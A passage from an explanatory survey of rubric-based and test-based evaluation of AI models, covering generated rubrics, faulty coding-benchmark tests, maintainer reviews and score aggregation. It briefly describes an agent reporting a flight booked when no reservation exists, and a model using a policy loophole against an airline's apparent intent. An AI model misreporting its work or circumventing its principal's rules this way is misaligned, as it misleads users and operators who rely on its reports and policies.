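| Rubric 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Rubric 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0.44 |

Training makes rubrics like the first more likely. Besides the main reward, smaller rewards favour rubrics and items that separate the responses, and a penalty applies to items that give the same verdicts as another item in the rubric. These additions matter little. For the middle-sized version of GenRubric, the average correlation with expert rubrics' rankings was 0.324 before this training, 0.438 with the main reward alone and 0.452 with the additions.

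Chen and colleagues measured those correlations on 700 questions in health, finance, law and research, each with an expert rubric and responses from eight models. Rubrics written by GPT-5.2, the best general-purpose model they tested, reached 0.434. GenRubric had a larger lead in picking the best response, agreeing with the experts 38% of the time, compared with 22% for GPT-5.2. But when the researchers kept only the three responses to each question that scored highest on the expert rubric, the correlation fell to 0.209. Generated rubrics are much better at separating good answers from poor ones than at ranking good answers.

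The method also misses criteria that the model never generates. If none of the eight rubrics mentions drug allergies, no response loses points for ignoring them, and the training gives the generator no reason to add the item. Consensus among rubrics from one model can fill in an item that some of them omit, but only if others include it.

### Testing a generated rubric

Researchers usually test generated rubrics against expert ones. They either count how many of the expert rubric's items the generated rubric contains, or score the same responses with both rubrics and compare the scores. These two tests can give opposite results, as they did for FinAutoRubric, a system that writes rubrics for financial research questions.

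*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the idea that criteria have to come from grading, because its method produces them without using any responses. Experts write general guidance once, including what evidence is acceptable and how to allocate points. For each question, an AI agent then researches the values that a correct answer should contain, and an agent from a different model family reopens the sources and recalculates those values. Ordinary code enforces rules about dates and points.

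Lee and colleagues compared the generated rubrics with expert rubrics from three benchmarks, using eight models' responses to each question. They also tested five other generators. In the table, rank agreement is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, and the score gap is the average difference between the generated and expert rubrics' scores, in percentage points. An expert item counts as matched only if a generated item has the same requirement and expected value. The first figure in each cell is for FinAutoRubric and the second is for the best other generator on that measure.

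| Benchmark | Rank agreement | Score gap (lower is better) | Expert items matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 0.616 / 0.522 | 19.0 / 26.1 | 60.8% / 32.5% |
| FrontierFinance | 0.510 / 0.536 | 22.2 / 20.7 | 40.7% / 32.9% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 0.678 / 0.620 | 19.2 / 19.9 | 80.8% / 46.4% |

FinAutoRubric matched more expert items than any rival on all three benchmarks, but its advantage in scoring is clear only on BigFinanceBench. On the other two, its differences from the strongest rival in both rank agreement and score gap are within the margin of error.

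The ranking of generators changes if a generated item counts as a match whenever it checks for the same thing as an expert's item, regardless of the expected value. A generator called Qworld then covers more expert items than FinAutoRubric on all three benchmarks, but its rank agreement is the lowest on all three. An item such as "states the company's debt ratio" matches the expert's item, but it passes both right and wrong answers because it doesn't include the correct ratio. A long list of such items scores well on overlap but gives evaluators little information about the responses.

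Both tests also depend on the expert rubric being right. To check this, Lee and colleagues asked three in-house analysts to choose between the expert and the generated rubric for 45 questions, without telling them which was which. The analysts chose FinAutoRubric's rubric in 107 of 135 judgements and the expert's in 21, with seven ties. They rarely preferred the expert rubrics from FrontierFinance, the benchmark on which FinAutoRubric agreed least with the experts. Those rubrics list many facts that the question doesn't ask for, so disagreeing with them may be a strength. However, the analysts' judgements are not fully independent of the system, because its bank of reusable criteria came from in-house analysts' questions.

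These results limit the case for grading first. In finance, much of a good answer consists of figures that a careful researcher can establish before grading. Criteria drift seems more likely to matter for tone, relevance or the treatment of a hashtag, which can't be settled by consulting a source.

### Editing the response

Neither overlap nor score agreement measures whether improving a response by one rubric would also improve it by the other. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) test this in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. They ask a model to edit its response as little as possible until it passes every item of one rubric, then grade the edited response on the other. If the original response fails four items of the expert rubric and the edited one fails three, the transfer is 25%. They also run the test in reverse, editing the response until it fails every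 item of the first rubric.

The experiment used 105 HealthBench questions, responses from GPT-5.6 Terra, and rubrics written by three other models. Edits that made a response fail the generated rubric also made it fail 55% to 70% of the expert items it had been passing. Edits that made a response pass the generated rubric barely improved its results on the expert items. Only the rubrics by Claude Opus 5 led to a statistically significant gain, with responses passing 11% of the expert items they had been failing.

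Part of this asymmetry could be an artefact, because the edits for failing every generated item cut responses to 42% of their original length, and a response that has lost more than half its text will fail most rubrics. But the asymmetry persisted when Skalnes and colleagues edited responses for one item at a time, which shortened them by only 8% on average when the aim was to fail the item. Making a response pass a generated item it had been failing improved no expert item in 82% to 87% of cases, while making it fail an item it had been passing worsened no expert item in 47% to 57%.

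A likely explanation is that a strong model already does the obvious things, which both rubrics include. The rubrics differ more in their other criteria, and those are the ones the response fails. A generated rubric may therefore be useful for detecting a drop in quality but a poor guide to improving it.

The older tests didn't show this. On the same data, they gave all three generators middling scores, mostly without significant differences between them. The overlap score was also unstable, falling from about 0.5 to as low as 0.1 under a stricter definition of a match. Testing only whether a rubric detects damage wouldn't help either, because that is the easier half of the problem. AutoMetrics gave lower scores to deliberately worsened outputs in 81% to 98% of cases.

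The result is also relevant to GenRubric, whose training rewards a similar kind of transfer, but between rubrics from the same generator. Skalnes and colleagues didn't test GenRubric, so it is an open question whether learning to satisfy its own alternative rubrics brings it closer to satisfying an expert's rubric.

### Disagreement as evidence about the rubric

When careful scorers give different verdicts on the same output, the criterion may have two meanings. All nine developers in the EvalGen study had a criterion against hashtags. One meant that the model shouldn't extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same Python check, which searched for the "#" character and suited only the second developer. Further grading couldn't have helped the first, because every candidate check relied on the same reading of the criterion. The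 remedy was to write two separate criteria.

An overall agreement figure can hide what graders disagree about. At least two of the three finance analysts gave the same verdict on 44 of the 45 questions, yet their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.03, partly because they chose FinAutoRubric so often that chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. The cases where they preferred the expert rubric are more useful. Two analysts mostly did so where FinAutoRubric gave points for intermediate steps. The third did so only on the benchmark where the expert rubric scored every step and FinAutoRubric did not. The analysts seem to disagree about whether an answer should earn points for its working, which an institution could settle in its guidance.

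Some disagreements between scorers have causes other than the rubric, as Borgohain and Mariathas found when they studied physicians' verdicts on HealthBench. If the same scorers divide in the same way over many outputs, they are probably applying different definitions. A division that changes from one output to the next is more likely to come from an ambiguous conversation or a careless verdict.

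### Rubrics fitted to known outputs

The main danger of finding criteria by grading is that the rubric will describe only the outputs its writers saw. It may fail to penalize failures that appear with a new model or a different kind of user, or faults that its writers have grown used to. Ryan and colleagues warn that measures built from narrow data can reflect quirks of the dataset. Writing the rubric first gives some protection, because an expert can prohibit a dangerous drug dose before any model has recommended one.

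The usual reply is that evaluators should develop the rubric on one set of outputs, then grade a second set by hand and look for bad outputs that no item catches. In EvalGen's trial on medical calls, the checks were selected using 16 graded outputs, and they missed two thirds of the bad outputs among all 84. Somebody has to read the missed outputs to find out whether the criteria were incomplete or the checks applied them badly. A second set from the same model also can't show how a future model will fail, so it needs to include outputs from other models and responses to unusual requests. Evaluators still need to ask which serious failures haven't happened yet.

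Revising the criteria also makes earlier and later scores incomparable. Suppose every output of a system contains two proper nouns and one other item. The system scores 0% if all items must be proper nouns, but 100% if only most must be. Someone who saw only the two scores would think the system had improved, when only the rule had changed.

Evaluators can deal with this by freezing the rubric, metric and scorer before the final run. Ryan and colleagues similarly made all their design choices on development data and kept the test data for the final results. Scores from before the freeze are then provisional, unless someone re-scores the old outputs with the final rubric. If the final run exposes a new kind of failure, evaluators can report it separately and add an item for it to the next version of the rubric. The freeze is meant to hold every system in the comparison to the same criteria,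 even if those criteria are incomplete.

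## The case for scoring only what can be checked

Freezing a rubric fixes its wording, but two scorers may still read an item differently. A third group of evaluators therefore includes an item only if a program, or a person reading only the output, can settle whether the output meets it. They rewrite or drop any other item. UK AISI's limits on grading models in autonomous-systems tasks are close to this view.

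An item that nobody can settle doesn't state a goal. This is the best reply to the objection that a tool shouldn't restrict the goal. An author who uses subjective wording of the kind Qi and colleagues found has given up control of the definition without noticing.

Other people can also reproduce the verdicts on checkable items. Scores on ResearcherBench depended on which LLM was the judge, but a program that counts words returns the same count for everyone, and anyone can verify it by hand.

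### Three kinds of grader

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* is a guide to testing agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. It calls scorers "graders" and compares three kinds.

| Grader | Typical methods | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Matching text, running tests, inspecting a database | Fast, cheap, reproducible, easy to debug | Fails valid answers that take an unexpected form; misses nuance |
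| Language model | Applying a rubric, comparing two answers | Flexible; copes with open-ended work | Costs more than code; verdicts can vary between runs; needs calibration against people |
| Human | Expert review, spot checks | Matches the judgement of expert users | Slow and expensive; often needs specialists |

Anthropic recommends scoring with code where possible, with models where code isn't enough, and with people sparingly, as a check on the other two. It says two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good task, and warns that "vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments".

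The rule about checking only the output works for agents only if the output includes the state in which the agent left its environment. Anthropic calls this state the *outcome* and distinguishes it from the *transcript*, the full record of what the agent wrote and did. An agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database contains no reservation. Someone who read only the transcript would probably pass the agent, but a program that queried the database would fail it.

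Anthropic also advises evaluators to grade what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect. But some goals concern the steps, as in the guide's example of an agent handling a refund for a frustrated customer. Evaluators can confirm the refund in the database, but they need the conversation to judge whether the agent was sympathetic.

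### Verifiable and semantic items

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write rubrics for about 110,000 questions. A rule-based program scores *verifiable* rubric items, such as a word limit or a required format, and an LLM judge scores *semantic* items, such as depth of reasoning or tone. Both return 1 or 0, so the metric treats their scores alike.

All four chest-pain items are semantic, because a word search can't settle them reliably. If evaluators admitted only verifiable items, they would have to discard the whole rubric, so the more defensible version of the rule also allows a human reader to check items. Li and colleagues similarly want observable evidence to be able to settle every item, including the semantic ones.

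They also removed all negative items (penalties) from their rubrics. A model trained with these items included scored 63.2 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 when the rubrics had only positive items. They attribute the gap to the judge's low accuracy on negative items.

The same policy would remove item D, the 8-point penalty for giving a drug dose without asking about allergies. If the clinician instead awarded 8 points to any reply that doesn't do this, a blank reply would earn 8 of the 26 available points, because it contains no drug dose.

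### Rewriting a vague item

Suppose a clinician wants replies about high blood pressure to meet the item "gives up-to-date information". Nobody can tell whether a reply does this from its text alone, because that depends on current medical guidance. A checkable version might be "cites at least one clinical guideline, and none from before 2024". Someone with no medical training could apply it, and a program probably could too. The table applies both versions to four invented replies.

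| Reply | Up to date? | Meets the new item? |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a 2025 guideline and reports its advice correctly | yes | yes |
| Cites the 2025 guideline but gives advice that it withdrew | no | yes |
| Cites a 2019 guideline that is still in force | yes | no |
| Gives current advice without citing anything | yes | no |

The new item measures the age of the citations, which is related to the age of the advice but often differs from it. A reply could pass by citing an invented guideline with a recent date.

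The clinician could keep more of the meaning by writing current advice into the item, such as the blood pressure at which treatment should start. Any reader could then compare the reply with the item. But someone would have to research the right figure for every question and revise it whenever the guidance changed. The item would also cover only that figure, so a reply could state it correctly and still recommend an outdated drug.

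Defenders of checkable items can accept all of this. They can reply that anyone who reads the new item can see that it checks dates and can object to that, whereas the old wording didn't show what a particular scorer would count as up to date. This defence assumes that people notice when a check is narrower than the goal. Software is a good place to test that assumption, because a program can run code to check whether it works.

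### Tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a coding benchmark built from problems that developers had fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while the other checks that the rest of the software still works. A solution has to pass every test. Because the tests come from the original human fix, they sometimes check for details of it that a correct solution doesn't need.

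OpenAI tried to remove such cases in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems from the 500. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name failed.
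- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One human fix had resolved three separate problems, and the tests checked all three, but the description given to the model covered only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems in the audit. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and faulty tests are one cause of such failures. About 82 of them were faulty, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are. The audit didn't cover the other 362. Even 16% is a lot for a benchmark on which the best score was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 problems unsolved.

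Overly specific tests also favour models that have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI, but withdrew that advice in July 2026, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's explanation, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks by examining the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgements, counting 200 as broken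 (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, counted 249 (34.1%). The two reviews are not fully independent, because neither covered the 445 unflagged tasks and the engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming their own view.

OpenAI conducted both audits, and it benefits if people blame the tests for its models' failures. But it had also created one of the benchmarks and recommended the other, so the findings reflect badly on its earlier work. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers some outside support. It reports an audit of the full benchmark that classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. OpenAI's totals also include tasks whose main fault is that the tests are too weak, which doesn't make a task unsolvable. Without those tasks, its two totals fall to 23.3% and 24.7%, close to the top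 of the outside estimate.

### Tests that accept unfinished work

A check can also be too lenient. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, has twice compared automatic tests with human review of the same code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's success rate on tests written by the projects' developers was 38%, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions and judged that none was ready to *merge* (add to the project). Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its main function. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, whereas the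 original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on a task. The sample was tiny, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects they were judging.

The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), deals with both weaknesses. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 solutions to 95 problems, written by five AI models. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years before, without being told which solutions were human and which were AI-written.

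The maintainers accepted 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its solutions accepted therefore scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. The models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the solutions than when the tests did, or 34.9 points lower without the adjustment. The maintainers rejected some solutions for style, but others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The tests therefore missed some faults they were supposed to catch, as well as qualities they were never designed to measure.

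The models may still be capable of writing acceptable code, since they had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use, although METR told them that the solutions had passed tests and asked them to overlook missing tests.

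Defenders of automatic tests can also fairly cite the 68% figure. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human solutions, although all of them had passed the tests and the projects had once accepted them. Some of these rejections may be due to changes in the projects' standards. But if the rest reflect personal taste, the maintainers' judgments are closer to the real goal than the tests but less consistent.

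METR found little sign that tests were rejecting valid solutions, the fault that worried OpenAI. Its maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 problems, a small sample that METR hadn't chosen at random, and found only one problem where the tests had done this. OpenAI's count, however, included any test that *could* reject a correct solution, even if no model had submitted a solution that it wrongly rejected.

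### A failure that was better for the user

Sometimes a check is wrong because its author didn't think of a good answer. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* reports an example Anthropic gives from τ2-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers. A customer wanted to change a flight on a Basic Economy ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow, so the expected answer was to refuse. But the policy let any passenger upgrade to a different cabin, and passengers in other cabins could change flights, so Claude Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the ticket and then changing the flight. The benchmark marked this as a failure, but Anthropic considers it a better solution for the user.

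The airline might disagree. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's description of this behaviour as technically within the letter of the policy, and asks whose wishes the model should follow. If the airline wanted its agents to find legitimate ways to help, the check was too narrow. If the restriction was there to make flexible tickets worth buying, the model had found a loophole and the verdict was reasonable. The check is clear, but it doesn't show which of these the airline wanted.

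### Finding and repairing the faults

The main reply to all these cases is that people found the faults and could explain them. OpenAI's engineers, for example, could point to the line that imported `get_annotation`. An LLM judge scoring the same solutions on "fixes the problem well" might have made just as many mistakes, but no error message would have led anyone to them.

Fixing a benchmark can also change its scores substantially. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing research results. A researcher at Anthropic then found several faults, including a check that rejected "96.12" because the correct answer was listed as "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, the score rose to 95%. It's unclear how much of the gain came from each change.

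But a fault that people can find may still go unnoticed for a long time. SWE-bench Verified was itself a repaired benchmark, and OpenAI took another 18 months to report how many faults remained. OpenAI says that AI models now make such faults easier to detect, and the agents' review of SWE-bench Pro supports this. The agents were worse than the engineers at spotting weak tests, which they named as the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, compared with the engineers' 9.4%.

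Weak tests, which accept bad solutions, are harder to find than tests that reject good ones, because people usually investigate failures. Developers have little reason to question an undeserved pass. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified began with problems that a model had failed, so it was unlikely to find weak tests. METR found undeserved passes by having people read code that had already passed.

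Some of what those readers noticed could become new checks. A program can detect bad formatting and measure how much of the code the tests cover. It is much harder to write a program that decides whether documentation is helpful or code is easy to maintain. If evaluators delete helpfulness and maintainability from the rubric, later reviewers will have no written standard for judging whether the remaining checks are too narrow.

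This is a good reason to keep an item that no program can check, even if it doesn't count towards the score. For coding agents, Anthropic suggests using tests for correctness and an LLM judge with a rubric for overall quality. Evaluators who don't trust the judge could give the quality items a weight of zero, have people grade a sample of passing solutions on them, and publish the results next to the test score.

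## Whether item verdicts add up to quality

Evaluators who give some items a weight of zero still assume that the verdicts on the rest add up to the quality of the output. Sadler (2009) argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that this assumption fails for essays, designs and other complex student work, however carefully the grader applies each criterion.

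Sadler, who studies university assessment, contrasts two ways of grading. In *analytic* grading, the grader judges each criterion separately and usually combines the judgments with a formula. In *holistic* grading, the grader judges the whole work and then gives reasons. Experienced graders often find that the two disagree. They may consider a work brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them. They commonly respond by adjusting the criterion scores until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves. Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, and he doesn't say how often this happens.

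The chest-pain rubric has the same weakness. A reply could tell the user in plain language to go to an emergency department, ask how long the pain has lasted and recommend no drugs, but then add that the cause is probably indigestion, so the user could wait an hour to see if it passes. That reply would score 18 out of 18, even though a user who waited might die at home.

The clinician could add an item against false reassurance, but Sadler doubts that such additions would ever make a rubric complete. Any list of criteria is a sample from a much larger pool. He once collected more than 50 criteria for written work from published lists, while a typical rubric has 6 to 12. Criteria also affect one another. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and a formula that treats each criterion separately ignores how they combine. In the chest-pain reply, the reassurance is harmful because it undoes the emergency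 advice.

AI evaluators could borrow a demanding test he suggests for rubrics. They would look for an excellent output that does badly on some item, and for a poor output that does well on every item. If a serious search finds neither, the items probably cover what matters.

Sadler limits his argument to work whose quality no list of criteria can fully capture. He exempts, for example, a problem-solving method judged only on whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it handles hard cases. He also concedes that holistic graders have faults. The previous paper and what they know about the student affect their grades, and they become more lenient or severe as they go along. In some of the research he reviews, formulas predicted outcomes as well as experts did, and formulas with random weights sometimes worked nearly as well as those with carefully estimated ones. He replies that a prediction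 can be compared with what later happens, whereas a grade can be compared only with other people's judgments. That is a fair reply, but it also means that nobody can show independently that the holistic grade is right.

### Comparing whole outputs

In pairwise comparison, a scorer judges whole outputs without a fixed scale by choosing the better of two. Sadler doesn't propose this, but it would reduce one fault he describes, that graders become more severe during the day, because the added severity would apply to both outputs. Anthropic lists pairwise comparison among the methods for using a language model to grade agents.

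The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method, turns many such choices into a score for each system. It gives every system a positive number, its strength, and assumes that:

probability that X beats Y = strength of X ÷ (strength of X + strength of Y)

Suppose chatbot X wins 60 of its 90 comparisons with Y, and Y wins 60 of its 90 with Z. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit both results, since 4/(4+2) and 2/(2+1) both equal two thirds. The model then predicts that X will beat Z in 4/(4+1), or 80%, of comparisons, although nobody has compared them. If X won only half of those comparisons, no strengths would fit all three results. This might happen if, for instance, the judges valued different things in different pairs.

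Strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions, because only the ratios matter. A high strength therefore means only that a system beats the others in the comparison, which could all be dangerous. If a clinician prefers Response 1 to Response 2, the method also records the preference but not the careless drug dose in the first or the missing emergency advice in the second, so a developer can't tell what to fix. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models, which learn to predict such preferences, need many comparisons and tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting.

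### Weights and duplicates

Evaluators need separate items to find out what is wrong with an output, and if they also want a single score, they need a rule for combining the verdicts. Most choose a weighted sum. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, each item can add or subtract up to 10 points, as in HealthBench.

Duplicating an item gives its topic more weight, as splitting an item does. Suppose the clinician adds a fifth item to the chest-pain rubric, "advises calling an ambulance or going to hospital now", which is worth 10 points and means almost the same as item A. Response 1 meets both items. The positive points now total 28, so Response 1 scores 0.54 with 15 points, while Response 2 still has 8 points and scores 0.29. The ranking has reversed, although the original weights, the verdicts on the original items and the replies are unchanged.

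Sadler observes that criteria that look distinct on paper often blur together when graders apply them, so careful reading may not catch every duplicate. Evaluators can also look for pairs of items that receive the same verdict as each other on almost every output. They then have to decide whether the two items overlap or describe different behaviours that happen to occur together.

Minor items can add up in the same way. Gunjal and colleagues weighted essential items at 1.0, important ones at 0.7 and optional ones at 0.3. Four optional items therefore outweigh an essential one, which is probably not what a rubric writer means by "essential".

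### Penalties, normalisation and clipping

With yes/no verdicts on positive items, omissions and errors both score zero. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) scores them differently on some of its dimensions. A response gets full points for meeting a criterion, half for partly meeting it and none for omitting it, but loses half the points for an error. One response met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, and scored 35.71 out of 100. If the three omissions had been errors, it would have scored 14.29.

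The size of the penalty also determines when guessing improves a model's average score. If a correct statement gains 1 point and an error loses 0.5, guessing scores better on average than staying silent when the model is right more than a third of the time. A clinic might want a much higher threshold for a drug dose.

Dividing by the available points, or *normalisation*, lets evaluators average scores across conversations with rubrics of different lengths. Without it, a question with 40 items could count for far more than one with 10. The result depends on whether the denominator includes penalties. HealthBench leaves them out. Gunjal and colleagues instead word each pitfall positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", and include its weight. If the clinician did this with item D, Response 1 would have 13 of 26 points and Response 2 would have 16. Response 2 would still score higher,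 but the gap would shrink from 0.17 to 0.12, and no reply could score below zero.

The order of clipping and averaging determines how much a single very bad reply counts. Suppose two chatbots each score 0.5 in nine conversations out of ten. In the tenth, one gives a useless reply that scores 0 and the other gives a harmful reply that scores −1. If the evaluator clips each score at 0, both chatbots average 0.45. If the evaluator clips only the mean, the chatbot that gave the harmful reply gets 0.35. Clipping only the mean therefore suits an evaluator who worries more about rare disasters than about one odd conversation dominating the result. In the cancer study, evaluators clip every response's score on each dimension. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that combines medical benchmarks into an index, reports that evaluators clip only the final mean on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's later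 benchmark of 525 conversations with clinicians.

### Items that nothing else can make up for

In any sum, strength on one item can make up for weakness on another. Sadler calls this a *compensatory* rule. He also mentions *conjunctive* rules, which require a minimum standard on every criterion, and *disjunctive* rules, which require a high enough standard on just one. He suspects that good graders often follow such rules without realising it, which would explain some of their disagreements with the formula.

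Evaluators can combine the two approaches with a *gate*, a condition an output must meet before the sum counts. The table shows the original chest-pain verdicts with different gates applied.

| Rule | Response 1 | Response 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.28 | 0.44 | Response 2 |
| Weighted sum, but 0 if the reply doesn't advise emergency care (A) | 0.28 | 0 | Response 1 |
| Weighted sum, but 0 if the reply gives a careless drug dose (D) | 0 | 0.44 | Response 2 |
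| Both gates | 0 | 0 | Neither |

With both gates, the metric rejects both replies, which may be the most sensible result. The sum could not have produced it.

A very large weight can partly substitute for a gate. If item A were worth more than 16 points, a reply that missed it could never outscore one that met it. But a reply without emergency advice would still earn some points for plain language, and those points would raise the average score over many conversations.

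A gate makes the whole score depend on a single verdict. If the scorer wrongly decides that Response 2 meets item A, Response 2's score rises from 0 to 1.00 under the first gate. Evaluators should therefore use gates only for items that the scorer applies reliably, which may not be the most important items.

### All items or partial credit

The strictest conjunctive rule passes an output only if it meets every item. PhysicianBench, one of the benchmarks in *InclusionMed*, applies this rule to agents that work with electronic health records. It has 100 cases and 670 checkpoints, and an agent has to pass every checkpoint in a case to pass the case. *InclusionMed* reports failure rates for each type of checkpoint, so readers can work out how the same models would do with partial credit.

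| Model | Checkpoints passed | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 608 of 670 (91%) | 62% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 602 of 670 (90%) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 595 of 670 (89%) | 61% |
| Kimi K3 | 538 of 670 (80%) | 33% |

The gap between the first and last models grows from 10 percentage points to 29. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also change places, but there was only one attempt at each of the 100 cases, so differences this small may be due to chance.

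The two columns are equally accurate but serve different readers. A hospital that wants to hand over a whole task needs to know how often the agent completes it without a mistake. A developer learns more from the checkpoints, because Claude Fable 5.1's 38 failed cases averaged fewer than two failed checkpoints each (62 in total). The strict rule also magnifies faults in the benchmark, because one badly written checkpoint fails the case for every model. Anthropic leaves the choice open and lists three ways to combine graders: a weighted total that must reach a threshold, a requirement that every grader pass the output, or a mixture of the two.

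The same issue arises when evaluators combine benchmarks. The InclusionMed index is a plain average of five benchmarks, only some of which give partial credit. An average also hides differences between benchmarks. GPT-6 Luna, for example, ranked eighth of 22 models on reasoning but twentieth on carrying out tasks.

### Repeated attempts

If an agent attempts a task several times, evaluators can again demand one success or insist on all of them. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

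pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If each independent attempt has a 75% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds (pass@k, with k = 3) is about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^k) is about 42%. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers rely on every time. In practice, pass@k means little unless someone can recognise which attempt succeeded.

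Evaluators have to calculate two figures for each task, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds and the chance that every attempt does, and then average each figure across tasks. Suppose one agent has a 75% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while another always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both succeed in 75% of attempts. With three attempts per task, the first agent has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once and a 42% chance of succeeding every time. The second gets 75% on both measures, so only the first agent could benefit from retries.

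UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes other ways to combine scores from several attempts in Inspect. If three of five attempts are correct, the mean is 0.6, while the most common score and the maximum are both 1. A rule that requires at least four correct attempts gives 0.

### Letting the judge combine the items

An evaluator can also use a rubric without calculating the score from item verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two approaches by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on scores from an LLM judge. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge gives a verdict on each item, and the score is a weighted sum of the verdicts. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric, with each item labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10.

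Implicit aggregation produced the strongest models overall, on both HealthBench and a set of multiple-choice science questions. The single rating did well on HealthBench even though that benchmark adds up weighted verdicts, which favours training on summed verdicts. The rubric items still mattered, as a model trained on ratings made without a rubric scored 23.9% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, compared with 35.9% when the judge had one.

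This gives Sadler some support, since a judge that sees everything at once can take account of combinations and treat one failure as decisive. The support is limited because the researchers set the weights by hand and tried only one set for their item-specific rubrics, so a better set might have closed the gap. They also compared the models that resulted from training, which tests the scores only indirectly. They acknowledge that explicit weights are easier to interpret. With a single rating, nobody can tell how much the missing emergency advice lowered Response 2's score.

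Machine translation researchers have had the same argument for longer. Freitag and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to mark every error in the output of leading systems, then added up the errors, counting a major one five times as much as most minor ones. The resulting ranking differed substantially from one based on crowdworkers' overall ratings, and it put human translations clearly ahead of machine ones. Because the raters had changed as well as the method, the weighting alone can't explain the difference. In 2024 the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs the field's shared evaluations, adopted a hybrid called *error span annotation* for its main task. Annotators mark errors as minor or major, which makes them look closely at the passage, and then give it an overall score from 0 to 100 that isn't calculated from the marks.

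### Correcting for length

A long answer has more chances to meet positive items, so a sum may reward length. HealthBench Professional corrects for this in the metric. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, gives the formula:

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

For HealthBench Professional, c is 0.0000294, so a response loses 2.9 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters above 2,000. The report also applies the formula to HealthBench Hard, a difficult part of the original benchmark, with a larger c that raises the deduction to 7.8 points per 1,000 characters.

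The length adjustment decides which of two models wins on HealthBench Hard. After the adjustment, KMed-31B scored 25.25 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.21. Their answers averaged about 4,100 and 1,700 characters respectively, so their scores before the adjustment must have been roughly 42 and 39. Taken literally, the formula also gives an empty reply 16 points out of 100 on this benchmark.

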